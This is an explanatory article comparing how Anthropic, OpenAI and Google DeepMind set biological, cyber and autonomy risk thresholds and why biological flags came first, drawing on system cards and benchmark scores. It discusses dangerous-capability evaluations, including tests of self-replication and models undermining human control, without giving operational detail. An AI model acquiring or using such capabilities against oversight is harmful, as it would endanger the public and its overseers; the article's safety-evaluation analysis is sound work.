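# Why frontier AI models were flagged for biological risk before cyber and autonomy risk

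## What does it mean to flag an AI model for biological, cyber or autonomy risk?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Only a few companies build them, and three of these, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety policies. A safety policy lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous on a very large scale, and the protections the company will add once a model has those abilities. Biological risk is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic and Google DeepMind group it with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as CBRN, while OpenAI pairs it with chemical risk. Cyber risk is the risk that a model helps people attack computer systems or carries out attacks itself. Autonomy risk concerns what a model could do without a person directing it, above all speeding up or taking over the research that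 produces new AI models.

A developer flags a model when it publicly treats the model as being at, or possibly at, one of these danger levels, or when it reports that the model has set off an early warning. Anthropic and OpenAI both raised their first flags over biology, in 2025. OpenAI raised its first cyber flag in February 2026 and had raised none for AI self-improvement by July 2026. Models may have become dangerous in biology first, but the order of the flags does not establish this, because a flag does not always mean that a model has the ability in question, and developers define danger differently across areas.

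### How a safety policy works

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The versions that matter most for the flags of 2025 are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The companies write and revise these rules themselves. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act.

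Each policy rests on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, that call for stronger safeguards. A developer could instead try to estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, or measure the computing power used to train a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared these options in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). It concluded that capability is a less direct measure of danger than a risk estimate but much easier to test, and a better guide to danger than computing power.

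OpenAI sets a threshold for an ability only if it could cause harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Abilities that fail one of these conditions go on a research list. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction, was on that list in 2025 because OpenAI judged that its own account of the threat was not yet developed enough.

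Crossing a threshold commits the developer to two broad kinds of protection, against misuse by the model's users and against theft of its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who had them could run the model with its protections removed. Anthropic's stronger set of safeguards is called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes separate AI systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related information, as well as payments to outsiders who find ways around these systems. Anthropic also counts more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

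The consequences also vary by area. OpenAI's High threshold, the lower of two, requires misuse safeguards and security controls for both biology and cyber. For cyber, it also requires protections against the model itself acting harmfully when OpenAI uses it widely in-house. For AI self-improvement, it requires only the security controls. Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

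### From test results to a decision

Developers begin by testing the model. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. It tries to test versions of the model that almost never refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do. If the results are unclear, the company can order slower work: laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations, or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

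At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, weighs how far it can trust the tests, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. OpenAI's earlier models fell short on at least one of its main cyber tests. After considering those results alongside other evidence, the advisory group and leadership decided that the models did not reach High, and so they were not flagged.

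Anthropic instead requires staff to make a positive case that a model is unlikely to reach any threshold. They must do this when the model is notably more capable than the last one the company fully examined, or when six months of improvements in technique have accumulated. They have to map the likely threats, show by experiment that the model lacks the necessary skills, and forecast how the results may change before the next evaluation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then judge whether the case is good enough. If it is not, Anthropic must act as though the model has passed the threshold. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic anticipates that this could lead to a substantial period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold, but the company adds the safeguards anyway because it cannot rule out the danger.

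Google DeepMind uses what it calls early warning evaluations, with an alert threshold for each danger level. An alert prompts a closer assessment, involving outside experts if necessary, and a response plan. The September 2025 revision of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* concedes that these assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis," which could fairly be said of all three.

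### The thresholds of 2025

The table paraphrases the first-tier thresholds, meaning the lowest levels at which each policy called for stronger safeguards.

| Developer | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version of May 2025) | CBRN-3: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy CBRN weapons | No formal threshold. "Cyber Operations" was under ongoing assessment | AI R&D-4: the model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
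| OpenAI (version of April 2025) | High: the model can give novices with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | High: the model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations, including by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | High, AI self-improvement: the model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
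| Google DeepMind (February to September 2025) | CBRN uplift 1: the model can significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols, substantially increasing the ability to cause a mass casualty event | Cyber uplift 1: the model can significantly assist high-impact attacks, cutting their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. Cyber autonomy 1: it can drastically cut the cost of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security, for example through full automation | Machine learning R&D uplift 1: the model can make, or has made, AI progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate. Machine learning R&D autonomy 1: it can fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost |

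Anthropic's row has no cyber threshold. The company listed cyber operations as a capability that might need stronger safeguards, but said that the right threshold was not yet clear and that defensive uses of the same skills might make such safeguards unnecessary. It promised to test for cyber ability and document notable results. Because the written policy had no cyber threshold in 2025, the absence of a formal cyber flag from Anthropic that year is weak evidence about what its models could do.

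The autonomy column covers less than its heading suggests. All three developers had earlier set thresholds for autonomy in a broader sense, such as a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, but had dropped or demoted them by the spring of 2025. Anthropic turned its threshold into a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint prompts further testing and preparation but does not by itself trigger ASL-3. OpenAI moved self-replication and long-range autonomy to its research list. Google DeepMind removed its separate autonomy domain and covered most of that risk in an exploratory section on models that undermine human control. The firm thresholds that remained were mostly about AI research, so an "autonomy flag" in this period would in practice have concerned a model's ability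 to automate the developers' own work.

The policies have kept changing. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision dropped the cyber autonomy level and kept only the uplift level, and the company published another version in April 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 has main sections on risk reports and a safety roadmap.

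### Three things a flag can mean

Sometimes a developer concludes that a model really has reached the threshold. The clearest example is OpenAI's Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that the model met Critical, the upper of its two cyber thresholds. It based this on automated benchmarks and expert-led tests, in which the model found previously unknown flaws in well-defended software and turned them into working attacks.

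More often, the developer has not concluded that the model crossed the threshold but flags it as a precaution because it cannot rule that out. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some stand-in tasks for CBRN work, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, and it reserved the right to remove the protections if further study showed that they were unnecessary. OpenAI's first cyber flag was also precautionary. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report for a coding model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High. The model had passed all three main cyber tests, but OpenAI considers passing them necessary, not sufficient, for a High rating.

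Astra went through both stages in under four weeks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on August 7 only that it could not rule out Critical ability. It still tightened security at once and paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not meet the new requirements. The precautionary flag therefore had much of the practical effect of a confirmed one.

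An early-warning alert is weaker than either. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds well below its capability thresholds, which mark the danger level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company can assume that no model it builds before the next round of testing will reach the danger level. In the spring of 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the capability threshold. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Its alert was a weaker claim than the flag Anthropic announced that same season for a different risk.

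Precautionary flags complicate any argument based on when models were flagged. Whether a company raises one depends on both what the model can do and how convincingly the company's tests can show that an ability is missing. A model might get a biological flag but no cyber flag because it was better at biology, or because its developer had good evidence that it failed at cyber tasks and no equally good evidence for biology.

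### Helping a person or doing the work

The biological thresholds all concern uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available resources, such as the internet. The Frontier Model Forum compared the policies of six companies in May 2025 and found slight variations on one idea, which it called "non-expert uplift," meaning that a model significantly enables people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon.

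Any such definition needs a baseline, and the companies chose different ones. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021. Anthropic uses the online resources of 2023 and imagines an attacker with funding and up to a year to work, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. A fixed date keeps the standard from drifting as ordinary tools improve. The Forum acknowledged that developers have to use their own judgement about what counts as "significant". A commentator on the web forum LessWrong complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's biological threshold leaves it unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, and called the cyber threshold vague as well.

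Under an uplift threshold, a person still carries out the act, and the model has to be a good adviser rather than just a source of isolated facts. The experts Anthropic consulted thought most of the danger lay in help with long processes over repeated conversations. The person still has to find a laboratory and materials and do the physical work, so the Forum warned that information alone may not be enough to produce a weapon.

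OpenAI's cyber threshold first refers to removing bottlenecks, which could cover help to a human attacker, but both routes it specifies involve automation. The model must either run an operation from beginning to end or find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. The company's self-improvement threshold is set at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career research engineer to work with. Anthropic's research threshold goes further and requires a model that can fully replace a junior researcher. A model that coached beginners expertly but could not work reliably alone could therefore cross OpenAI's biological threshold without reaching its cyber or self-improvement thresholds.

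The distinction between uplift and automation only partly matches the one between biology and the other risks. Google DeepMind had both an uplift level and an autonomy level for cyber risk, and its 2025 alert concerned the uplift level. Two companies testing for "cyber risk" in the same months were, to some extent, looking for different things.

### Five possible explanations

Several explanations could account for why the biological flags came first, and more than one could be true. Biology may be unusually rich in written knowledge, which models absorb in training. The biological thresholds may require less long-horizon execution, in which a model works through many dependent steps and recovers from errors without human guidance. Developers may have been more cautious about biology and acted on weaker evidence there because a biological attack could kill so many people. They may have used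 tests that made biological ability easier to detect or its absence harder to prove. They may also have looked for biological risk first.

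## Did biological flags really come first?

Biology came first at Anthropic and OpenAI, at least among the flags that triggered stronger safeguards. But Google's first alert was for cyber, and persuasion was ahead of biology in both OpenAI's older risk ratings and a comparison of 18 models by a laboratory in Shanghai.

### The order at Anthropic and OpenAI

Before May 2025, Anthropic had released all its models under ASL-2, a baseline standard that includes training a model to refuse dangerous CBRN requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. The company had determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Claude Opus 4, did not need stronger protections, but it acknowledged that models in the near future might. Claude Opus 4 was the first to launch under ASL-3, a standard meant to defend against sophisticated non-state attackers. The new protections against misuse covered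 only CBRN weapons.

OpenAI followed on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a system that can research questions on the web, operate a browser and run code. At launch, OpenAI said it would treat the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It also tested the agent's cyber ability, which it placed below High. According to the system card, the agent did about as well on more than 100 public hacking exercises as o3 and o4-mini, two models OpenAI had released in April. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the same precautionary High rating in biology and chemistry, in almost the same words, to the reasoning model in the GPT-5 system.

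OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber on February 5, 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a little under seven months after its first biological flag. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in both biology and cyber, but found that none reached High in AI self-improvement.

| Date | Model | Biology | Cyber | AI research |
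|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Precautionary flag (ASL-3) | No formal threshold | No flag |
| July 17, 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Precautionary flag (High) | Below High | No flag |
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 (reasoning model) | Precautionary flag (High) | No flag | No flag |
| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Precautionary flag (High) | Below High |
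| July 9, 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High | Treated as High | Below High |

Most of the biology column follows from a single decision in July 2025, when OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Its stronger successors could hardly receive a lower rating, so the five rows are not independent evidence. Anthropic's row, for Claude Opus 4, shows that biology came before AI research at the company, but it can't show whether biology came before cyber because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that year.

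### Google's alerts came in the opposite order

By May 9, 2025, shortly before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift. The model reached no other alert threshold. If an early warning counts as a flag, the first flag any of the three companies raised in 2025 was for cyber risk.

The alert rested largely on a new kind of test. Google's existing cyber tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of information. Poor results on these could show that a model was unable to automate whole attacks, but not that it was unable to help a human attacker, who might use it at stages the exercises left out. Google therefore studied real attacks with experts and identified four skills that such attacks require: gathering information, building tools, using tools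 and avoiding detection. It then matched about 50 challenges from an outside company to those skills. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, where "hard" means the level of an experienced security professional.

Google concluded from these results only that a revised model might reach the capability threshold within the next few months. It did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could already deliver the tenfold cut in costs that the threshold requires. The model still failed most of the hard challenges, which Google considered the most representative of real attacks. In CBRN, the same model gave accurate, detailed technical answers and offered slightly more help than searching public sources would. But Google found that it could not consistently get a user through the key bottleneck stages, and did not issue a CBRN alert.

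That alert came on August 1, 2025, with Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that tests several possible answers in parallel. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. Its scores on multiple-choice tests had risen again, but the decision depended mainly on its general capabilities and on the judgement of 15 experts, eight internal and seven external, who worked through specific attack scenarios with it. The company asked them how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the baseline chance of success, but they estimated that the model helped substantially more than web searches with some stages of an attack.

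Deep Think met Google DeepMind's alert thresholds for both CBRN and cyber. The company concluded that the model was below the cyber capability threshold but could not rule out that it had reached the CBRN one. It therefore launched Deep Think with systems to block dangerous answers, usage monitoring, and a process for disabling abusive accounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already met the cyber alert threshold, so Google's first alert was for cyber, but its first precautionary flag was for CBRN. This makes the company only a partial exception to the pattern at Anthropic and OpenAI.

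The two kinds of flag were fairly similar in practice. The cyber alert also led to safeguards, some of which Google had deployed by August.

Further analysis soon resolved the doubt about CBRN. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, confirmed that Deep Think was below the CBRN capability threshold. The company's new model, Gemini 3 Pro, met the alert threshold for cyber but not for CBRN or any other area. Google DeepMind kept its CBRN protections in place as a precaution.

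Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on a set of questions about laboratory work and about the same on virology troubleshooting, but the standard had changed. Since its September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind's framework has given more weight to the additional real-world harm expected from a model and less to its abilities in isolation. On that basis, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate but added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail an attacker with modest resources would need. The model's cyber abilities had clearly grown. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the original skills test, compared with 4 for Deep Think, although it completed none of the 13 challenges in a newer version from beginning to end. Which area was ahead at Google in 2025 therefore depends on the month and the version of the policy in force.

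### Persuasion came first in OpenAI's older ratings

OpenAI published graded ratings for about a year before it flagged anything as High. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: persuasion, CBRN, model autonomy and cybersecurity. It could release a model only if the rating was Medium or below once safeguards were in place. A Medium rating was closer to Google's alerts than to the later High flags, although OpenAI did not present it as a formal warning.

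| Model | Date | Persuasion | Biology (CBRN) | Autonomy | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Borderline Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini | Early 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

GPT-4o only just reached Medium for persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The model's attempts were no more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, which was enough to rate its text Medium. Its voice mode stayed at Low. GPT-4o was much further from Medium in the other areas. Given ten attempts at each capture-the-flag exercise, it solved 19% of those at high-school level and almost none of the harder ones.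 It also failed all 100 trials of a test in which it had to copy and sustain itself without help.

OpenAI (2024) flagged biology next. It rated o1, its first family of models trained to reason at length before answering, Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. An early version, o1-preview, had already received the same ratings. OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal and the model could not replace the hands-on laboratory skills that non-experts lack, but it thought the ability might be an early sign of what was to come. It increased its monitoring for both CBRN and persuasion. OpenAI still rated o1 Low for cyber, where it solved 46% of the high-school exercises and 13% at each of the two higher levels.

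Autonomy reached Medium before cyber did. OpenAI gave o3-mini this rating because the model had improved at coding and research engineering, although it still did poorly on tests of the real machine learning research ability needed for a High rating. Cyber first reached Medium with deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports. By then, biology was closer to High than cyber was, though both were rated Medium. OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would be rated High, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon. In cyber, none of the models it tested reached High, even when it counted attempts in which a model might have found the solution online.

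Biology was thus also ahead of cyber and autonomy at the Medium level, months before OpenAI raised any High flag. This is evidence that the order in 2025 and 2026 did not result only from the decision on ChatGPT agent. But at Medium, persuasion was ahead of biology and autonomy was ahead of cyber, whereas at High, OpenAI flagged cyber and had still not flagged AI self-improvement.

Changes to the categories account for some of this difference. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework narrowed the autonomy category to self-improvement and dropped persuasion. In the first system card under the new framework, for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI tracked only three categories and found that neither model reached High in any of them. Persuasion could no longer produce a High flag however persuasive the models became, so biology came first only among the categories OpenAI still tracked.

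In the new framework, OpenAI wrote that its tests showed even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cyber. It flagged ChatGPT agent for biology three months later.

### One method applied to many models

In all of these cases a company judged its own models against its own definitions. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, instead tested 18 models from seven developers (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI) by a single method in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025). In each area of risk it used a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for dangers it considered intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine release. A model between the lines is in the yellow zone and needs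 stronger protections and a controlled release. A model past the red line should not be developed or released any further until its developer has dealt with the risk.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory placed most of the models in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation without reservation. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it thought any firmer claim would require detailed threat modelling and closer study. For self-replication, which is an autonomy risk in the broader sense, it placed most models in the green zone and certain reasoning models in the yellow zone.

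The laboratory's judgement on biology was therefore close to a precautionary flag, and it varied by task. Its summary puts the models in the yellow zone for hazardous biological and chemical knowledge but in the green zone for troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The knowledge tests also measured how readily a model refused to answer, so a model could do badly because it refused too rarely, not only because it knew more than others.

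The comparison cannot confirm or refute any of the companies' flags, because it did not include the models they flagged in 2025. The laboratory considered only models available by July 10, and it tested Claude Sonnet 4 rather than Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison does provide some evidence that the order was not peculiar to the way Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their policies. The laboratory is in another country and used its own warning lines, but it was also more worried about biology than about cyber or AI research. Like OpenAI in its older ratings, it rated persuasion as a higher risk than any of these.

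### The pattern that needs explaining

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the first flag that triggered stronger safeguards was for biology. OpenAI raised its first cyber flag almost seven months after its biological one, and had raised none for AI self-improvement by July 2026. At Google, the order depended on the type of flag. Google reported a cyber alert about three months before its first CBRN alert, but CBRN was the first area in which it could not rule out that a model had reached the capability threshold itself.

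## Did biology come first because so much of it is written knowledge?

Biologists publish their methods in journals, textbooks and online forums, including how to grow cells, alter genes and work out why an experiment failed. Language models could learn much of biology because they train on much of this text, which might be why they were flagged for biological risk first.

The argument assumes that language models absorb written knowledge before they acquire many other abilities, and that a lack of knowledge is a main obstacle for an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon. If both are true, models should approach the biological threshold early, because that threshold concerns how much they can help such a person. The argument explains why biology came before cyber and AI research only if there is also less to read about those two fields, or if reading gets people less far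 in them.

### How models learn biology from text

According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the training data of large language models (LLMs) include scientific papers, books and online discussions about biology. A general-purpose model therefore learns about virology and genetic engineering even though nobody designed it for biology.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) supports this account with an experiment. The researchers trained several small language models from scratch, one on an ordinary collection of text and the others on the same collection after removing documents about biology that someone could misuse. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the collection. On the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, the unfiltered model scored about 50%, where guessing would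 give 25%. The filtered models lacked most of this knowledge, but their unrelated abilities did not suffer. They also resisted learning the missing material through up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training on it.

The unfiltered model is also some evidence that models learn this knowledge early. It was far smaller than a frontier model, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to make it competitive even with the best models of its size, yet it learned a fair amount of specialised biology. The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, which matters for models that can search the web.

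If models learn biology mainly by reading, they should be better at recalling facts than at tasks that are hard to learn from text. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) allows a rough check because it lists human scores next to the model's.

| Test | What it covers | Grok 4.1 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | Knowledge that someone could misuse | 87% | 61% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only questions | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 61% | 22% |
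| ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting common laboratory protocols, multiple choice | 79% | 79% |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding and correcting mistakes in common protocols | 37% | 38% |
| CloningScenarios | Multi-step problems in genetic cloning | 46% | 60% |
| FigQA | Interpreting figures from biology papers | 34% | 77% |

Grok 4.1 scored well above humans on knowledge and virology questions, about the same on common protocols, and below them on multi-step problems and figures. This is roughly what one would expect of a system that had learned from text. However, xAI warns that the human scores probably understate how well specialists can do on questions in their exact area.

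*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks they can do at a computer, provides similar evidence. Several models got perfect scores on tasks with methods described in the scientific literature or public documentation. They did worst on a task with no published method, which required applying general principles to a new problem. But there were only three tasks, and that one may have been harder for other reasons.

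Nuclear weapons may offer a contrast to biology. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote that it did not expect its models to help much with nuclear weapons, partly because governments restrict the relevant information, which makes models less likely to train on it. That fits the argument that biology came first because so much of it is written down, but xAI had not tested its models for nuclear ability.

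### The Virology Capabilities Test

Much of the evidence that models rival human experts comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), made by SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological catastrophes. The test has 322 questions, some with images, about practical laboratory work such as isolating viruses, growing tissue and finding out why an experiment went wrong. SecureBio chose methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous. A test-taker has to select every correct answer to a question, so guessing seldom works.

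According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in science, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them. A year later, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52%, and SecureBio found that it outscored every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before.

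xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, reports the most recent score, which is higher still at 67.4%. But xAI does not say whether it used the whole test, and Grok 4 had already scored 60% on the text-only questions a year earlier. The improvement since then may therefore be smaller than a comparison with GPT-5.5's 52% suggests.

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude had made the same progress, going within a year from scoring below world-class experts on the VCT to comfortably above them. The company noted that the experts were answering questions in their own fields. A model's lead therefore can't come only from knowing a little about many specialities.

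### OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent

The results were more mixed for ChatGPT agent, the first system OpenAI flagged for biological risk. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports on three sets of troubleshooting questions for which OpenAI had human scores.

One consisted of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, many similar to those in the VCT. Every model OpenAI tested, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%.

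For another, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions about common published protocols and made them open-ended. Each describes a procedure containing a serious error and the failed result, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience. The median expert scored 42%, and the experts' consensus scored 54%. ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's other models but scored below both. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for o3 with web browsing, just above the median expert, but it lowered that score after further work to exclude contamination, where a model could have found the answers instead of working them out.

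The last set was about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people seldom write down. OpenAI wrote these multiple-choice questions with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents, and never published them. Some have answers that a person could get only by contacting a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Others concern problems familiar only to people who have tried a procedure. All the models scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

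The models compared worst with experts on the questions about published protocols, which is odd if biology came first because so much of it is written down. The format is a likely reason. In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to recognise the right answer, while the protocol questions required it to diagnose the problem and write a solution. The models had read the relevant literature, but that was evidently not enough for them to do this as well as a typical expert.

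OpenAI has given two different human baselines for its virology questions. In July 2025 it gave 40%, which it called the average human score. By February 2026, when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it was using 22.1%, which it called the median for domain experts. It described the questions in the same words both times and did not explain the change. The lower figure is identical to the published expert score on the VCT, so OpenAI probably took it from there. It is less clear why the earlier figure was so much higher. The marking may have differed, since people score better when they only have to choose the best answer than when they must find every correct one. The models beat both baselines, but their lead looks much larger against the lower one. A score of 45% is five points above the old baseline and about twice the new one.

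### Can a model teach what people do not write down?

These tests support the claim that models know a great deal of biology, but they are weaker evidence that a lack of knowledge is what stops an untrained attacker. Anthropic argues that it increasingly is, because other obstacles have shrunk. DNA synthesis has become cheaper, suppliers sell standard reagent kits, and basic laboratory equipment is easy to get. The internet already offers plenty of information, but much of it is contradictory or misleading, and a model might be able to help someone whose experiment has just failed, which a website can't do.

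The usual objection is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Anthropic itself cites subtle visual cues that a reaction is ready and parts of a protocol that nobody recorded. The objection combines two claims: a model could not have learned from text what people never wrote down, and even if the model did know it, a beginner might not be able to learn it from written advice.

The test results are fairly good evidence against the claim that models can't have this knowledge. OpenAI wrote its tacit-knowledge questions specifically to test for it, and the models outscored most of the experts. The VCT also covers tacit and visual knowledge. Perhaps more of this know-how exists in writing than people assumed, scattered across theses, methods sections and forum posts. Models might also work out some answers from general principles, or pick up clues from the options in a multiple-choice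 question. We can't distinguish between these possibilities from the scores alone.

OpenAI later built a harder test, TroubleshootingBench, to rule out some of them. It asked scientists to write out procedures they had used themselves, and to change several steps substantially if they had adapted a procedure from a publication. The scientists then wrote three questions about realistic errors in each of 52 protocols, and the model had to answer in its own words. When OpenAI gave the test to 12 other experts, the score at the 80th percentile was only 36.4%, so even a strong scientist missed most of the errors in other people's procedures. Some practical knowledge may be so specific to one laboratory that outscoring experts from elsewhere is less impressive than it sounds.

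The claim that beginners can't learn such things from text is harder to check with a written test, because a question can cover only tacit knowledge that someone has put into words. It can't show whether a person who reads the answer has the manual skill to use it, or would notice the problem without being prompted.

Seven biosecurity experts who spent several hours each with ChatGPT agent had similar doubts. They told OpenAI that the model could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience, but that an inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate with some biology, would still need practical skills and critical judgement. The model also got some details wrong, and the experts thought these errors could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for semi-experienced people. They were most concerned about a resourceful,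 persistent novice.

Anthropic suggests that tacit knowledge may matter less than many people think, citing a laboratory trial with eight participants in which even those who had only the internet did surprisingly well. But if beginners can manage with the internet alone, they have less need of a model. It seems plausible that knowledge is the main obstacle for people with some laboratory experience, but less plausible for the beginners whom the biological thresholds mostly describe.

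### Models beat experts long before the first flag

OpenAI did not flag a model as soon as one scored above experts on knowledge questions. In 2024, it reported that GPT-4o scored 69% on its tacit-knowledge questions, above the 63% it later gave for an expert at the 80th percentile. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI counted the model's consensus answer over ten attempts. GPT-4o also beat the 40% baseline on the virology questions, but OpenAI had rated it Low for CBRN risk.

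ChatGPT agent, which was flagged, scored no higher on those virology questions than earlier models had, so the test did not detect whatever distinguished it from them.

In an assessment for OpenAI, SecureBio's specialists found that ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at tasks that required finding and combining several sources, and about as good at tasks that did not. On ten very difficult questions whose answers appeared in a single publication or had to come from a particular set of publications, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Two virologists also found that the agent cited obscure papers more accurately than previous models and could handle background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request.

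The argument might therefore work better if it included a model's ability to find and combine written knowledge, as well as the knowledge it retains from training. That would fit the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, in which models that had never learned certain information could use it when someone gave it to them. But it still does not explain the date of OpenAI's flag. Deep research could already find and combine written knowledge five months earlier, and OpenAI rated it only Medium. The company described ChatGPT agent as only an incremental improvement on models already close to the threshold, so the decision also depended on how cautious it chose to be.

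The timing fits Anthropic somewhat better, since it flagged Claude Opus 4 around the time its models overtook the experts on the VCT. But a high score does not always lead to a flag. In August 2026, xAI concluded that Grok 4.6 was below the company's safety thresholds for biological knowledge, though the model scored 67.4% on the VCT.

Written knowledge may still have brought models close to the biological threshold sooner than to the cyber and autonomy thresholds, but developers did not simply wait for a model to outscore experts before flagging it.

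### Security experts publish their knowledge too

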